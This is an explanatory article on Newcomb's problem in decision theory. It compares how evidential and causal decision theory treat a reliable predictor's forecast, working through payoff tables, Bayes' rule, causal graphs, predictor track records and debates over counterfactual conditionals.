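# Non-causal dependence between a choice and a reliable prediction of it

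## What is Newcomb's problem, and how do the two standard theories solve it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose, given their beliefs and aims. The person choosing, called the agent, may take one box or two. A predictor has already forecast the choice and, based on that forecast, has either put money in one of the boxes or left it empty. The agent can no longer change the forecast, but the predictor is right so often that the choice is strong evidence of what the forecast was. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts that evidence when ranking the two acts, and causal decision theory (CDT) does not. The theories therefore recommend opposite acts here, though they agree about most everyday decisions.

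William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960, according to the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it three years later and introduced it to philosophy in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Martin Gardner described it in *Scientific American* in July 1973, and Nozick reviewed the readers' letters for Gardner's second column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, in March 1974. Of the first 148 correspondents, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The other 22 proposed ways to cheat or rejected the set-up as impossible.

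### The set-up

A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Yesterday the predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

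| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing (million in the box) | Predictor foresaw two-boxing (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick wrote of "enormous confidence" in the predictor's reliability but gave no figure. Kment gives one in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, where the agent is 99% confident that the prediction was right, and stays 99% confident on the supposition of either act. The second figure is accuracy given the act, which is the probability that the prediction was right, given what the agent does. Kment also rules out backward causation, so the choice has no influence on yesterday's forecast. For convenience, he assumes that the value of a sum of money equals the number of dollars. Someone who cared less about each further dollar would get different totals from the ones below.

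Nozick closed a loophole by stipulating that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that the agent will leave the choice to a random event such as a coin toss.

### Credence and expected value

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A conditional credence is the degree of belief in one proposition on the assumption that another is true, and it comes from a division:

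Cr(S | A) = Cr(S and A) / Cr(A), where Cr(A) is not zero.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent who has not yet decided gives credence 0.6 to one-boxing and 0.4 to two-boxing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time whichever act the agent chooses, the four possible combinations get these credences:

| | Million in the box | Box empty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.6 |
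| Two-boxing | 0.004 | 0.396 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.598 | 0.402 | 1 |

The agent's credence that the million is there is 0.598. Conditional on one-boxing it is 0.594/0.6, or 0.99, and conditional on two-boxing it is 0.004/0.4, or 0.01. An agent initially less inclined to one-box would have a credence lower than 0.598 but the same two conditional credences, because those depend only on the predictor's accuracy.

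The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The difficulty lies in choosing the probabilities, and a student who is wondering whether to study for an exam shows why. In *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* the student values passing after study at 1, failing after study at −8, passing without study at 5 and failing without study at −2. Not studying looks better whether the student passes or fails. But the student has a 90% chance of passing with study and a 20% chance without, so the expected values are:

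- Study: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1
- Don't study: 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6

The student should study, and EDT and CDT agree on this. The weights must be the probabilities of passing and failing *if* the student does the act in question. The two theories differ on what that "if" means.

### Evidential decision theory

EDT reads the "if" as a conditional credence. The value of an act A is the sum, over its possible outcomes O, of the credence in the outcome conditional on the act, multiplied by the value of the outcome:

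EV(A) = Σ Cr(O | A) × V(O)

In Newcomb's problem this gives:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One-boxing is ahead by $979,000, and it would still be ahead with a much less accurate predictor. If the accuracy given either act is *a*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*a* and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*a*, so the two are equal when *a* is 0.5005. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and said they would take one box from any predictor at least that accurate. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure $1,000, so even a slight shift in the probability of the million outweighs the $1,000.

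### Causal decision theory

CDT reads the "if" as a question about what the act would bring about. Its best-known version goes back to a letter that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in 1978. In place of the credence in an outcome conditional on the act, it uses the credence in a subjunctive conditional, "if I were to do A, then O would result":

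U(A) = Σ Cr(if I were to do A, O would result) × V(O)

Let *p* be the agent's credence that the million is in the opaque box. Since the predictor filled or did not fill the box yesterday, and nothing the agent does now can alter that, the million would be there if the agent were to one-box just in case it would be there if the agent were to two-box. Both conditionals have the credence *p*. So:

- One-boxing: *p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 1,000,000*p*
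- Two-boxing: *p* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000 = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000

Under CDT, two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *p*. The agent in the illustration, with *p* at 0.598, would value one-boxing at $598,000 and two-boxing at $599,000. For an agent who is nearly sure the box is empty, both values are much lower but still differ by $1,000, so CDT can rank the two acts without a value for *p*.

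The calculation depends on how we understand the subjunctive conditional. The standard form of CDT uses conditionals that hold the past fixed, or very nearly so, and state what would follow from the act. It does not use backtracking conditionals, which let the past differ to fit the supposed act, as in the natural remark "if I were to one-box, the predictor would have foreseen it."

Subjunctive conditionals also cause trouble where chance is involved, since it may be neither true nor false that a coin would land heads if someone were to toss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes two versions, by Brian Skyrms and David Lewis, that do without them. In Lewis's, the agent lists the hypotheses K about which of the outcomes that matter to the agent the present act would influence, and in what way. The agent then works out the value of the act under each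 hypothesis and averages the results, with the credences in the hypotheses as weights:

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × V(A and K)

The weight on each hypothesis K is the unconditional credence in it, not the credence conditional on the act. Newcomb's problem has two such hypotheses, one with the million in the box and one without, with credences *p* and 1 − *p*, so the totals are the same as before.

Gibbard and Harper called the EDT figure an act's *value*, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the agent was going to do the act. They called the CDT figure its *utility*, which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. They held that utility should guide choice, but defenders of EDT disagree.

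### Dominance

One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world. In the payoff table above, two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. Under the principle of dominance, an agent should prefer an act to any act it dominates.

In the student's case, not studying is better whether the student passes or fails, but it is still the wrong choice because studying raises the chance of passing. Dominance reasoning is therefore safe only when the states are independent of the acts, and this independence can be probabilistic or causal. Two propositions are probabilistically independent if learning one doesn't change the credence in the other, and causally independent if neither influences the other. Passing depends on studying in both senses, so both theories can reject dominance reasoning in this case.

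In Newcomb's problem the two kinds come apart. The contents of the box are causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it. Nozick pointed out that the same four payoffs also fit a second table, in which the states are whether the predictor got it right:

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

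Neither act dominates in this table. Its states are probabilistically independent of the acts, since the agent is 99% confident of a correct prediction either way, and calculating expected values from it gives EDT's $990,000 and $11,000 again. But the states depend causally on the acts, because once the predictor has made a forecast, the agent's choice determines whether it was right. So a decision theorist who requires probabilistic independence will use the second table, and one who requires causal independence will use the first, where two-boxing dominates. EDT and CDT disagree about which kind of independence matters, so a dominance argument cannot settle their dispute without assuming one side's answer.

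### A causal graph of the problem

If the choice does not influence the prediction, something else must connect them. The usual assumption is that they have a common cause, a factor that influences both and so makes them correlated. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, Schwarz takes the common cause to be the agent's disposition to one-box or two-box. The predictor learned something about that disposition yesterday, and the same disposition leads to the choice today.

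A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly influences. Schwarz's graph of Newcomb's problem has four:

```
            disposition
             /       \
            v         v
      prediction    choice
             \       /
              v     v
               payoff
```

No arrow joins the prediction and the choice. They are nevertheless correlated, because each carries information about the disposition.

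Within such a graph, we can suppose that the agent one-boxes either by conditioning or by intervening. Conditioning treats the act as information about the disposition that causes it, and therefore about the prediction, which the disposition also causes. Intervening, as Vassend (2022) describes it in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, cuts a variable off from all its usual causes and forces it to take a particular value. This removes the arrow from disposition to choice, so the act carries no information about the disposition, and only what lies downstream of the act can change. An intervention is written do(A) to distinguish it from learning that A.

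The agent from the earlier illustration can supply numbers. Suppose the disposition fully determines the choice, the agent's credence in a disposition to one-box is 0.6, and the predictor reads either disposition correctly 99% of the time. The credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing is then 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, which is 0.598, and it responds to the two operations as follows:

| | Supposing one-boxing | Supposing two-boxing |
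|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the act | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Intervening on the act | 0.598 | 0.598 |

Conditioning on the act changes the probability of the prediction, but intervening on the act does not. The first row contains the weights in the EDT calculation, and the second contains the single probability *p* that CDT uses for both acts. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, concluded from this that much of the dispute between the two camps is misplaced. In their view, it depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about.

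Schwarz doubts that CDT can rely so heavily on interventions. In the technical sense, an intervention needs some influence on the choice that is independent of the disposition. The example above has no such influence, because the disposition completely determines the choice and every error comes from the predictor misreading the disposition. Yet the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz therefore proposes returning to Skyrms's and Lewis's versions of CDT, which recommend two-boxing without mentioning interventions. It is thus safer to treat the cut arrow as showing how CDT calculates than as describing what happens when a person chooses.

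These calculations leave three questions open. The first is where the evidence comes from, since the 99% has so far been stipulated, and a predictor's record may or may not justify it for the agent now choosing. The second is whether the evidence should count at all when the choice cannot change what is in the box. The third is which other correlations should count if this one does. A gene that disposed people both to smoke and to develop cancer would link smoking to cancer through a common cause too, so anyone who takes the prediction into account when choosing has to decide whether to take the gene into account as well.

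## How does a reliable prediction make a choice evidence about what was predicted?

A choice is evidence about an earlier forecast if it is more probable given one forecast than given the other. This does not require any influence backwards in time. Wet streets in the morning are evidence that it rained overnight, though the streets did not bring the rain about. The strength of the evidence comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for reversing a conditional probability. Let A1 and A2 stand for one-boxing and two-boxing, and F1 and F2 for a forecast of each. Then:

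Cr(F1 | A1) = Cr(A1 | F1) × Cr(F1) / Cr(A1)

The same formula holds with F2 in place of F1. Dividing the first by the second cancels Cr(A1) and gives the odds on the two forecasts, supposing that the agent one-boxes:

Cr(F1 | A1) / Cr(F2 | A1) = [Cr(A1 | F1) / Cr(A1 | F2)] × [Cr(F1) / Cr(F2)]

The last fraction is the odds before we suppose anything about the act. The fraction in front of it, called the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which the act changes those odds. If the ratio is 1, the odds stay the same and the choice provides no evidence.

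The agent in the previous section gave credence 0.6 to one-boxing and faced a predictor who was right 99% of the time given either act. The odds on F1 start at 0.598 to 0.402, or about 1.5 to 1. One-boxing has probability 0.993 given F1 and 0.015 given F2, a likelihood ratio of about 67. Conditioning on one-boxing multiplies the odds by this ratio, which raises them to 99 to 1.

### Two kinds of accuracy

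"Right 99% of the time" can describe very different predictors. Accuracy given the act, as in the previous section, is Cr(F1 | A1) for one-boxing and Cr(F2 | A2) for two-boxing. Accuracy given the prediction is the probability that the agent acts as forecast, given the forecast, which is Cr(A1 | F1) for a one-boxing forecast and Cr(A2 | F2) for a two-boxing forecast. EDT needs accuracy given the act because it evaluates each act using the probabilities of what is in the box given that act.

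Suppose that 1,000 people have faced the boxes, 990 of them took both, and the predictor said "two boxes" every time.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Took both boxes | 0 | 990 | 990 |

Suppose a predictor forecasts two-boxing for all 1,000 people, and 990 of them take both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time, but the opaque box is empty for everyone. Taking one box is therefore no evidence of a million, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both. The same problem can arise when the forecasts vary. If the predictor chose 10 of the 1,000 people at random and forecast one-boxing for them, it would still be right about 98% of the time on average, and its forecasts would still be unrelated to people's choices.

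Now suppose the same mix of people faces a predictor who is right about 99% of the people who choose each act. The next table has 100,000 people instead of 1,000 so that every count is a whole number.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Took both boxes | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,980 | 98,020 | 100,000 |

The overall success rate is again 99%, but only half of the "one box" forecasts are right, because two-boxers are so common that 1% of them is as many people as 99% of the one-boxers. The choice is still strong evidence of the prediction, since 99% of the one-boxers found the million and only 1% of the two-boxers did. EDT's values are therefore the same $990,000 and $11,000 as before.

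What matters is how far the probability of the million differs between the two acts. If a1 is the accuracy given one-boxing and a2 the accuracy given two-boxing, the million has probability a1 given one-boxing and 1 − a2 given two-boxing. The gap is:

Cr(F1 | A1) − Cr(F1 | A2) = a1 + a2 − 1

For the predictor who always says "two boxes", the gap is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. For the second predictor, it is 0.98.

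### How large must the gap be?

Let *x* be the probability of the million given one-boxing and *y* its probability given two-boxing. EDT values one-boxing at 1,000,000*x* and two-boxing at 1,000,000*y* + 1,000, so it favors one-boxing when *x* − *y* is greater than 0.001, the sure $1,000 divided by the million. If the predictor has the same accuracy *a* given either act, *x* − *y* equals 2*a* − 1, so *a* must be greater than 50.05%, the threshold from the previous section.

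EDT recommends one-boxing whenever a1 and a2 add up to more than 1.001, and some very poor predictors meet this condition. Suppose a predictor recognises every two-boxer but only 0.2% of one-boxers. Nearly everyone who takes one box gets nothing, but EDT still recommends one-boxing, because a 0.2% chance of a million dollars has an expected value of $2,000, while two-boxing pays exactly $1,000.

In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow uses a predictor who is right only 60% of the time. The agent holds a sealed envelope with a cheque in it and can hand over £1,000 or keep it. The cheque is for £1,000,000 if the predictor predicted that the agent would pay, and for £1,000 otherwise. Counting only the agent's money, EDT values paying at £599,400 and keeping the money at £400,600. Gallow specifies that the predictor has played similar games with thousands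 of people and was equally reliable for those who paid and those who didn't. This equal reliability gives the predictor's accuracy conditional on each choice, which an overall success rate of 60% would not.

Many descriptions of the problem instead give the probability of a choice given a prediction of it. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, describes the predictor as good in the sense that the agent is very likely to one-box given a forecast of one-boxing, and to two-box given a forecast of two-boxing. He points out that EDT needs the probability of each forecast given a choice, and that deriving it requires an unconditional probability for each forecast. The table shows the effect of these unconditional probabilities when either prediction is 99% likely to be correct.

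| Credence that the forecast was one-boxing | Million, given one-boxing | Million, given two-boxing | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | one box |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | one box |
| 0.00001 | 0.00099 | 0.0000001 | both boxes |

In the last row, the agent thinks the predictor almost never predicts one-boxing. One-boxing then raises the probability of the million about a hundredfold, but the probability starts so low that it stays just below 0.001. So 99% accuracy given the prediction guarantees that the choice is some evidence of the prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence is strong enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

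### What can a track record support?

In a thought experiment, the author can stipulate the predictor's accuracy, but an agent who had to infer it from the predictor's record would first have to consider whether the past successes were luck. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue that a run of lucky guesses does not guarantee further success and that an agent facing a merely lucky predictor should take both boxes. They recommend one-boxing only where the success is lawlike, meaning that some reliable process produces it, whether or not the agent knows what the process is.

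This is right for an agent who knows which kind of predictor it is. Suppose instead that an agent has credence *c* that the predictor uses a method with 99% accuracy given either act, and credence 1 − *c* that it guesses by tossing a coin, and that the agent's own choice is no evidence about which is true. The gap is then 0.98*c*, and EDT recommends one-boxing once *c* is above roughly one in a thousand, even if the agent is almost certain that the record was luck.

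Even a fairly short record will usually raise *c* well beyond that. A coin-tosser has about one chance in a million of getting 20 forecasts right in a row, while a 99% method has an 82% chance. An agent who began with a credence of one in a thousand in the method would, after seeing 20 correct forecasts, give odds of more than 800 to 1 in its favour. But the 20 people must include a fair number who took one box, because if all of them took both, a predictor who always says "two boxes" would have the same record. Accuracy given one-boxing can only be learned from people who one-boxed, and in the first example above there were ten of those in a thousand.

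If the forecasts aren't accurate by luck, something connects them with the choices. Viger and his co-authors suggest a common cause. A person's psychology influences both the choice and the signs that the predictor reads, much as people's political opinions cluster, so that one opinion is a guide to another. A predictor might also work from a detailed model of how the agent reasons. A forum post, *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test*, proposes that two-boxers read the record as the work of an impressive psychologist, while one-boxers see something beyond ordinary psychology in it. EDT's recommendation depends on how much a prediction's probability differs between the choices, and a good psychologist could produce such a difference without anything beyond ordinary psychology.

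The prediction mechanism matters when the agent already knows what information the predictor used. Suppose a predictor asks 1,000 people whether they study philosophy, then predicts that those who do will two-box and everyone else will one-box.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophers who took one box | 0 | 5 |
| Philosophers who took both | 0 | 495 |
| Others who took one box | 495 | 0 |
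| Others who took both | 5 | 0 |

The predictor was right about 495 of the 500 one-boxers and 495 of the 500 two-boxers, so its accuracy given each act is 99%. A person's choice is excellent evidence about the forecast for an onlooker who knows only what that person chose. But a philosopher who knows how the method works knows that the box is empty whatever they choose, and a non-philosopher who knows the method can be equally sure that it is full. EDT therefore recommends that anyone who knows the method take both boxes.

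Here being a philosopher screens off the choice from the forecast. In general, a fact K screens off a correlation between an act A and a forecast F if the two are independent once K is known:

Cr(F | A and K) = Cr(F | K)

Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) use the same relation to answer the smoking gene example. In Newcomb's problem, this relation shows that a predictor's record can be accurate for both acts and still not apply to a particular agent, because the agent may know something about themselves that the record averages over.

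Viger and his co-authors describe a graduate student in philosophy who goes on a game show where an oracle has been right 99% of the time. She mentions that the oracle asked only about her subject. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. They treat her reasoning as what cost her the million. But if the forecast rested only on her answer, which she knew before she chose, taking one box would have been no evidence of a million. Their argument for one-boxing needs an oracle who responds to something the player does not already know. Elsewhere they describe such an oracle, whose forecasts draw on signs that players may be unaware of, even players who change their minds several times.

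Gallow reports that, in the same collection of essays, José Luis Bermúdez extends the point about self-knowledge to realistic cases in general. He holds that a real agent can gather all the readily available information about the forecast before deciding, so that the act adds no further information and EDT agrees with CDT. But that information would have to be nearly complete. With payoffs like these, EDT changes its recommendation only if the agent's self-knowledge reduces the gap from 0.98 to below 0.001. If the predictor used a brain scan that the agent has never seen, introspection is unlikely to recover so much of what the scan showed. If the predictor modelled the agent's reasoning, the agent may know all the considerations that went into the model and still not know which choice they will lead to until the deliberation is over.

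The correlation between act and prediction remains even when an agent becomes confident about what they will do. Suppose the prediction is 99% accurate given either act. An agent who is 99.9% sure of one-boxing is then nearly 99% sure that the million is there, but the probability of the million is still 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. To screen off the correlation, the agent would need to learn something that makes the million equally likely given either act.

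Reuben Stern, also writing in the collection, raises a different doubt about applying the predictor's record to the agent. According to Gallow, Stern holds that agents should regard themselves as unpredictable to the extent that the norms of practical rationality apply to them. The record is then mostly of people unlike the agent, who would be one of the few able to form an intention that can't be predicted from earlier facts. In the causal-graph terms of the previous section, this agent's choice is an intervention. Gallow accepts that for an agent who believed this, the choice would be no evidence about the prediction, and EDT would recommend two-boxing.

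The belief would need a good deal of support, though. The people in the record presumably deliberated too, and many of them may have thought themselves unpredictable. Nozick's original story gives the agent even less reason to hold it, because the predictor has often correctly forecast this agent's own choices, as well as those of similar people in the same situation. The earlier arithmetic also applies if *c* is the agent's credence in being predictable. For someone 99% sure of being an exception, the gap would still be 0.0098, almost ten times what EDT requires.

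### Does the story fix one set of probabilities?

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that Newcomb's problem is not properly posed, because one-boxers and two-boxers are answering questions about different games. Their argument turns on two ways of writing the joint probability of a choice and a forecast, that is, the probability of each combination of the two:

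P(choice, forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice, forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

They give each formula to an imaginary reasoner. "Fearful" uses the first, in which the predictor fixes P(forecast | choice), its accuracy given the act, and the agent is free to set P(choice). The agent does best against an accurate predictor by one-boxing with probability 1. "Realist" uses the second and takes the agent's freedom to mean that the agent can choose with any probabilities, independently of the forecast. The predictor then sets only P(forecast), and the agent does best by two-boxing.

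Wolpert and Benford then prove that nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the accuracy given either act is α, which is more than a half, and the agent has a probability *z* of two-boxing that is neither 0 nor 1. If the choice is independent of the forecast, the ratio of two-boxing to one-boxing must be the same after either forecast:

α*z* / [(1 − α)(1 − *z*)] = (1 − α)*z* / [α(1 − *z*)]

Cancelling *z* and 1 − *z* leaves α² = (1 − α)², which is true only when α is a half. So if the predictor is better than chance, the choice can be independent of the forecast only when one of the acts is certain. The proof holds for any accuracy better than chance, and Wolpert and Benford conclude that the usual emphasis on near-perfect prediction is a distraction. The value of α still matters to Fearful, who should take both boxes if it is between 0.5 and 0.5005.

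The proof is correct, and it shows that anyone who accepts the predictor's accuracy must also accept that the choice is evidence about the forecast. Causal decision theorists can accept this. In the previous section, EDT and CDT used the same joint distribution, in which the choice and the forecast were correlated, and differed only on which of its probabilities should guide the choice.

Realist reasons that the choice does not influence the forecast, and wrongly concludes from this that the two are independent. A graph with only two variables makes this mistake easier because it leaves out any common cause, such as the agent's disposition.

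Wolpert and Benford also count it as a strength that nothing in their analysis depends on time. The predictor could observe the choice after it is made and "retroactively predict" it. But a CDT agent would take one box if the predictor filled the boxes after seeing the choice, and both boxes if it filled them the day before. Because their analysis treats these as the same case, it leaves out what one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about.

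Part of the complaint still holds. Nozick gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. He also did not say whether it was accuracy given the act, and EDT yields no answer unless that is specified. Gallow finds that writers in the collection use the name "Newcomb's problem" for different decisions. Bermúdez counts only cases in which EDT and CDT disagree, and James Joyce sets five conditions, including that an earlier brain state matches the act with certainty. Huw Price and Yang Liu, by contrast, argue that the agent should regard the choice as a cause of the prediction. Stipulating the accuracy given each act, as Kment does, makes the evidence unambiguous but does not settle whether it should affect the choice.

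### Can an agent have a credence in each act while choosing?

The calculations so far have given the agent a credence in one-boxing. Levi objects that people cannot usefully deliberate about what to do while assigning probabilities to what they will do. His weak thesis is that an agent choosing among options must regard each as a serious possibility. His strong thesis is that the agent should not assign a probability to choosing any of them. He notes that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds something like the strong thesis.

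Levi's main argument is about betting. Suppose an agent can do *a* or *b* and prefers *a*. Someone offers a bet that pays S if the agent does *a*, at a price P. By accepting the bet and doing *a*, the agent gains a sure S − P in addition to the value of *a*, so any price below S is worth paying. If an agent's credence in a proposition is the highest price worth paying for a bet on it, divided by the stake, then the agent's credence in doing *a* is 1. Levi takes this to be full certainty, so *b* is no longer a serious possibility and, by the weak thesis, no longer an option. The same reasoning works for any set of options, so the only acts available to an agent would be rationally permissible ones, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the agent has these credences.

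The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz replied, in a paper that Levi quotes, that an agent's betting rate for *a* depends on the bet on *a* that the agent would accept on its own, not the bet the agent would accept in combination with doing *a*. Levi answers that considering the bet on its own means considering it when the agent is not choosing between *a* and *b*, and Levi has no objection to the credence in that situation.

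The dispute depends on whether betting prices measure belief when the person betting controls the outcome, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. Someone who is 60% likely to go to the cinema tonight would accept a large bet on going and then go. The offer changes what they will do, so the price they would pay doesn't measure how likely they were to go before the offer. This is a reason to stop using bets to measure people's credences in their own acts, but it does not show that people have no such credences. Levi says that his argument depends on equating credences with betting rates. He also accepts that an agent could coherently have credences in their own acts, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

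If Newcomb's problem specifies only how accurate the predictor is given each prediction, the agent also needs an unconditional probability for each prediction to find how likely that prediction is given an act. These probabilities, together with the accuracy, imply a probability for each act. Levi holds that a deliberating agent should have no probabilities for its own acts, and he concludes that this is not a proper decision problem and that EDT and CDT do not conflict over it.

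But the conclusion does not carry over to versions that state the accuracy given the act. One can treat the conditional credence as basic instead of defining it by a division, which would require a credence in the act. An agent can believe that the million is 99% likely given one-boxing without any view about how likely they are to one-box, just as an engineer can know how likely a bridge is to fail under a certain load without knowing how likely the load is. Levi allows this. He says the theories that survive his thesis evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, and they reach the same expected values as EDT.

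His thesis causes more trouble for the probabilities in CDT. If a predictor is 99% accurate given each act, an agent who has credence *p* that the million is in the box must have credence (*p* − 0.01)/0.98 in one-boxing. If *p* is 0.598, the credence in one-boxing is 0.6. An agent with no credence in the acts can therefore have no definite *p*. This doesn't matter in Newcomb's problem, because CDT ranks two-boxing first for every value of *p*, but it matters in other problems. Gallow describes one in which the agent must drink one of two vials, and a predictor who is 60% reliable has put poison in whichever vial it expected the agent to choose. (The agent can also pay for a coin toss, but that option isn't needed here.) If the agent has credence 0.7 in choosing the left vial, the probability that the poison is on the left is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.54, so CDT favours the right vial. But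 if the agent then leans towards the right vial, CDT favours the left one. On Joyce's version of CDT, the agent deliberates until they are equally likely to choose either vial, then picks one arbitrarily.

In this version of CDT, contrary to Levi and Spohn, an agent's credences in its own acts play a role in choice. They create a circle, since what the agent should do depends on what it expects to do. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a principle against circularity in choice, modelled on those that Bertrand Russell and others adopted to deal with the logical paradoxes. Gaifman derives from it the restrictions that Levi and Spohn place on predicting one's own choices. EDT's evaluation of the two vials does not involve the circle, because given either choice, the chosen vial is 60% likely to contain the poison, whatever credence the agent has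 in choosing it.

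## Should that evidence count when the choice cannot change the prediction?

Even when defenders of EDT and CDT agree that the choice is strong evidence of the prediction, they disagree about whether that evidence is a reason to take one box. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 39% accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and about 31% one-boxing. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still introduces the problem by presenting both sides' arguments.

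### Dominance and the better-informed adviser

Causal decision theorists start from the dominance argument for two-boxing. Because of cases like the exam student's, they apply dominance only to states the act cannot influence, such as what is already in the box.

With that restriction, the principle looks obvious in simple cases. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, gives the example of two bets on a fair coin that pay the same on heads, while one pays more on tails. Everyone would choose the bet that pays more on tails. But the toss is both causally and probabilistically independent of the bet, so EDT gives the same advice. An example that supported the causal restriction specifically would need an outcome that is causally independent of the choice but not probabilistically independent of it. Such examples closely resemble Newcomb's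 problem, about which the two sides already disagree.

A second argument appeals to the advice of a better-informed version of the agent, who has looked inside the opaque box and wants only to make the agent richer. This adviser would recommend taking both boxes whether or not the million is there. The agent therefore knows the advice without knowing what the adviser saw, and it seems perverse to go against it.

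Defenders of EDT cannot dismiss the adviser as mistaken. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that if both boxes are transparent, EDT itself recommends two-boxing once the agent has seen the contents. Before the agent looks, EDT recommends committing to one box, and even paying to do so. An EDT agent facing a closed box therefore rejects the advice it would give after looking inside.

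One-boxers can reply that the exam student has an adviser like this too. Someone who already knew the result would tell the student not to bother studying, whether the result was a pass or a fail. The student should study anyway, because the result depends on whether they do. To exclude this case, two-boxers must limit the argument to facts that the agent cannot influence, which is the same restriction they placed on dominance. The argument does reveal a real drawback of one-boxing, though, because one-boxers must accept that it can be rational to act against what they know they would want after learning more, even about something they can no longer affect.

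### Which conditionals should guide the choice?

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, an essay first published in 1978, use the name "counterfactuals" for the subjunctive conditionals in their version of CDT. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the definition of causal independence that leads them to two-boxing. A state S is causally independent of the choice between acts A and B just in case:

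(if A were done, S would hold) if and only if (if B were done, S would hold)

They take the million to satisfy this definition because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty.

The argument for taking both boxes depends on excluding backtracking conditionals, which let the past vary with the supposed choice. If an agent is about to take both boxes and the opaque one is empty, "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" is false with the past held fixed but true on the backtracking reading. Lewis says in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers distinguish the two readings and are persuaded only by the one that does not backtrack.

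Ordinary English allows both readings of the conditional. In *Two-boxing is irrational*, someone obsessive about sleeping for eight hours went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. "If I had got up at 6, I would have gone to bed at 10" sounds true when this person says it. However, the paper does not base its case on usage, and it grants that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate which conditional they mean. But this stipulation only tells us what CDT calculates, and we still need a reason to choose by that calculation.

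Terence Horgan challenged the ban on backtracking conditionals in his 1981 paper "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem", defending their use for this decision. If we hold the past fixed, we have to imagine a mistaken prediction for one of the two acts, even though the agent is almost certain that the prediction is correct. The backtracking reading instead holds the predictor's success fixed and lets the prediction vary with the act, so it compares situations that the agent considers likely given each act. Causal decision theorists can answer that the agent cannot choose between those situations. The box is full in one and empty in the other, and since its contents are already fixed, the agent can only decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

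Dorst takes the predictor's reliability to mean that it would be right in the vast majority of nearby possible worlds, those that differ only slightly from the actual one. He argues that Gibbard and Harper's own formula then recommends one-boxing. On the usual account, the counterfactual "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in the nearest worlds where A is true. If the predictor is right in every nearby world, then the box is full in the nearest world where the agent one-boxes and empty in the nearest world where the agent two-boxes. The million is then not independent of the choice in Gibbard and Harper's sense.

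Dorst describes someone whose last chance to visit the zoo is today. If this person went, it would have been true a year ago that they were one year away from going to the zoo. Today's choice doesn't cause anything to happen a year ago, yet the counterfactual definition counts that earlier fact as causally dependent on the choice. Dorst concludes that causal decision theorists must either accept a theory much closer to EDT or stop defining CDT by counterfactuals. He does not conclude that a choice causes the prediction of it.

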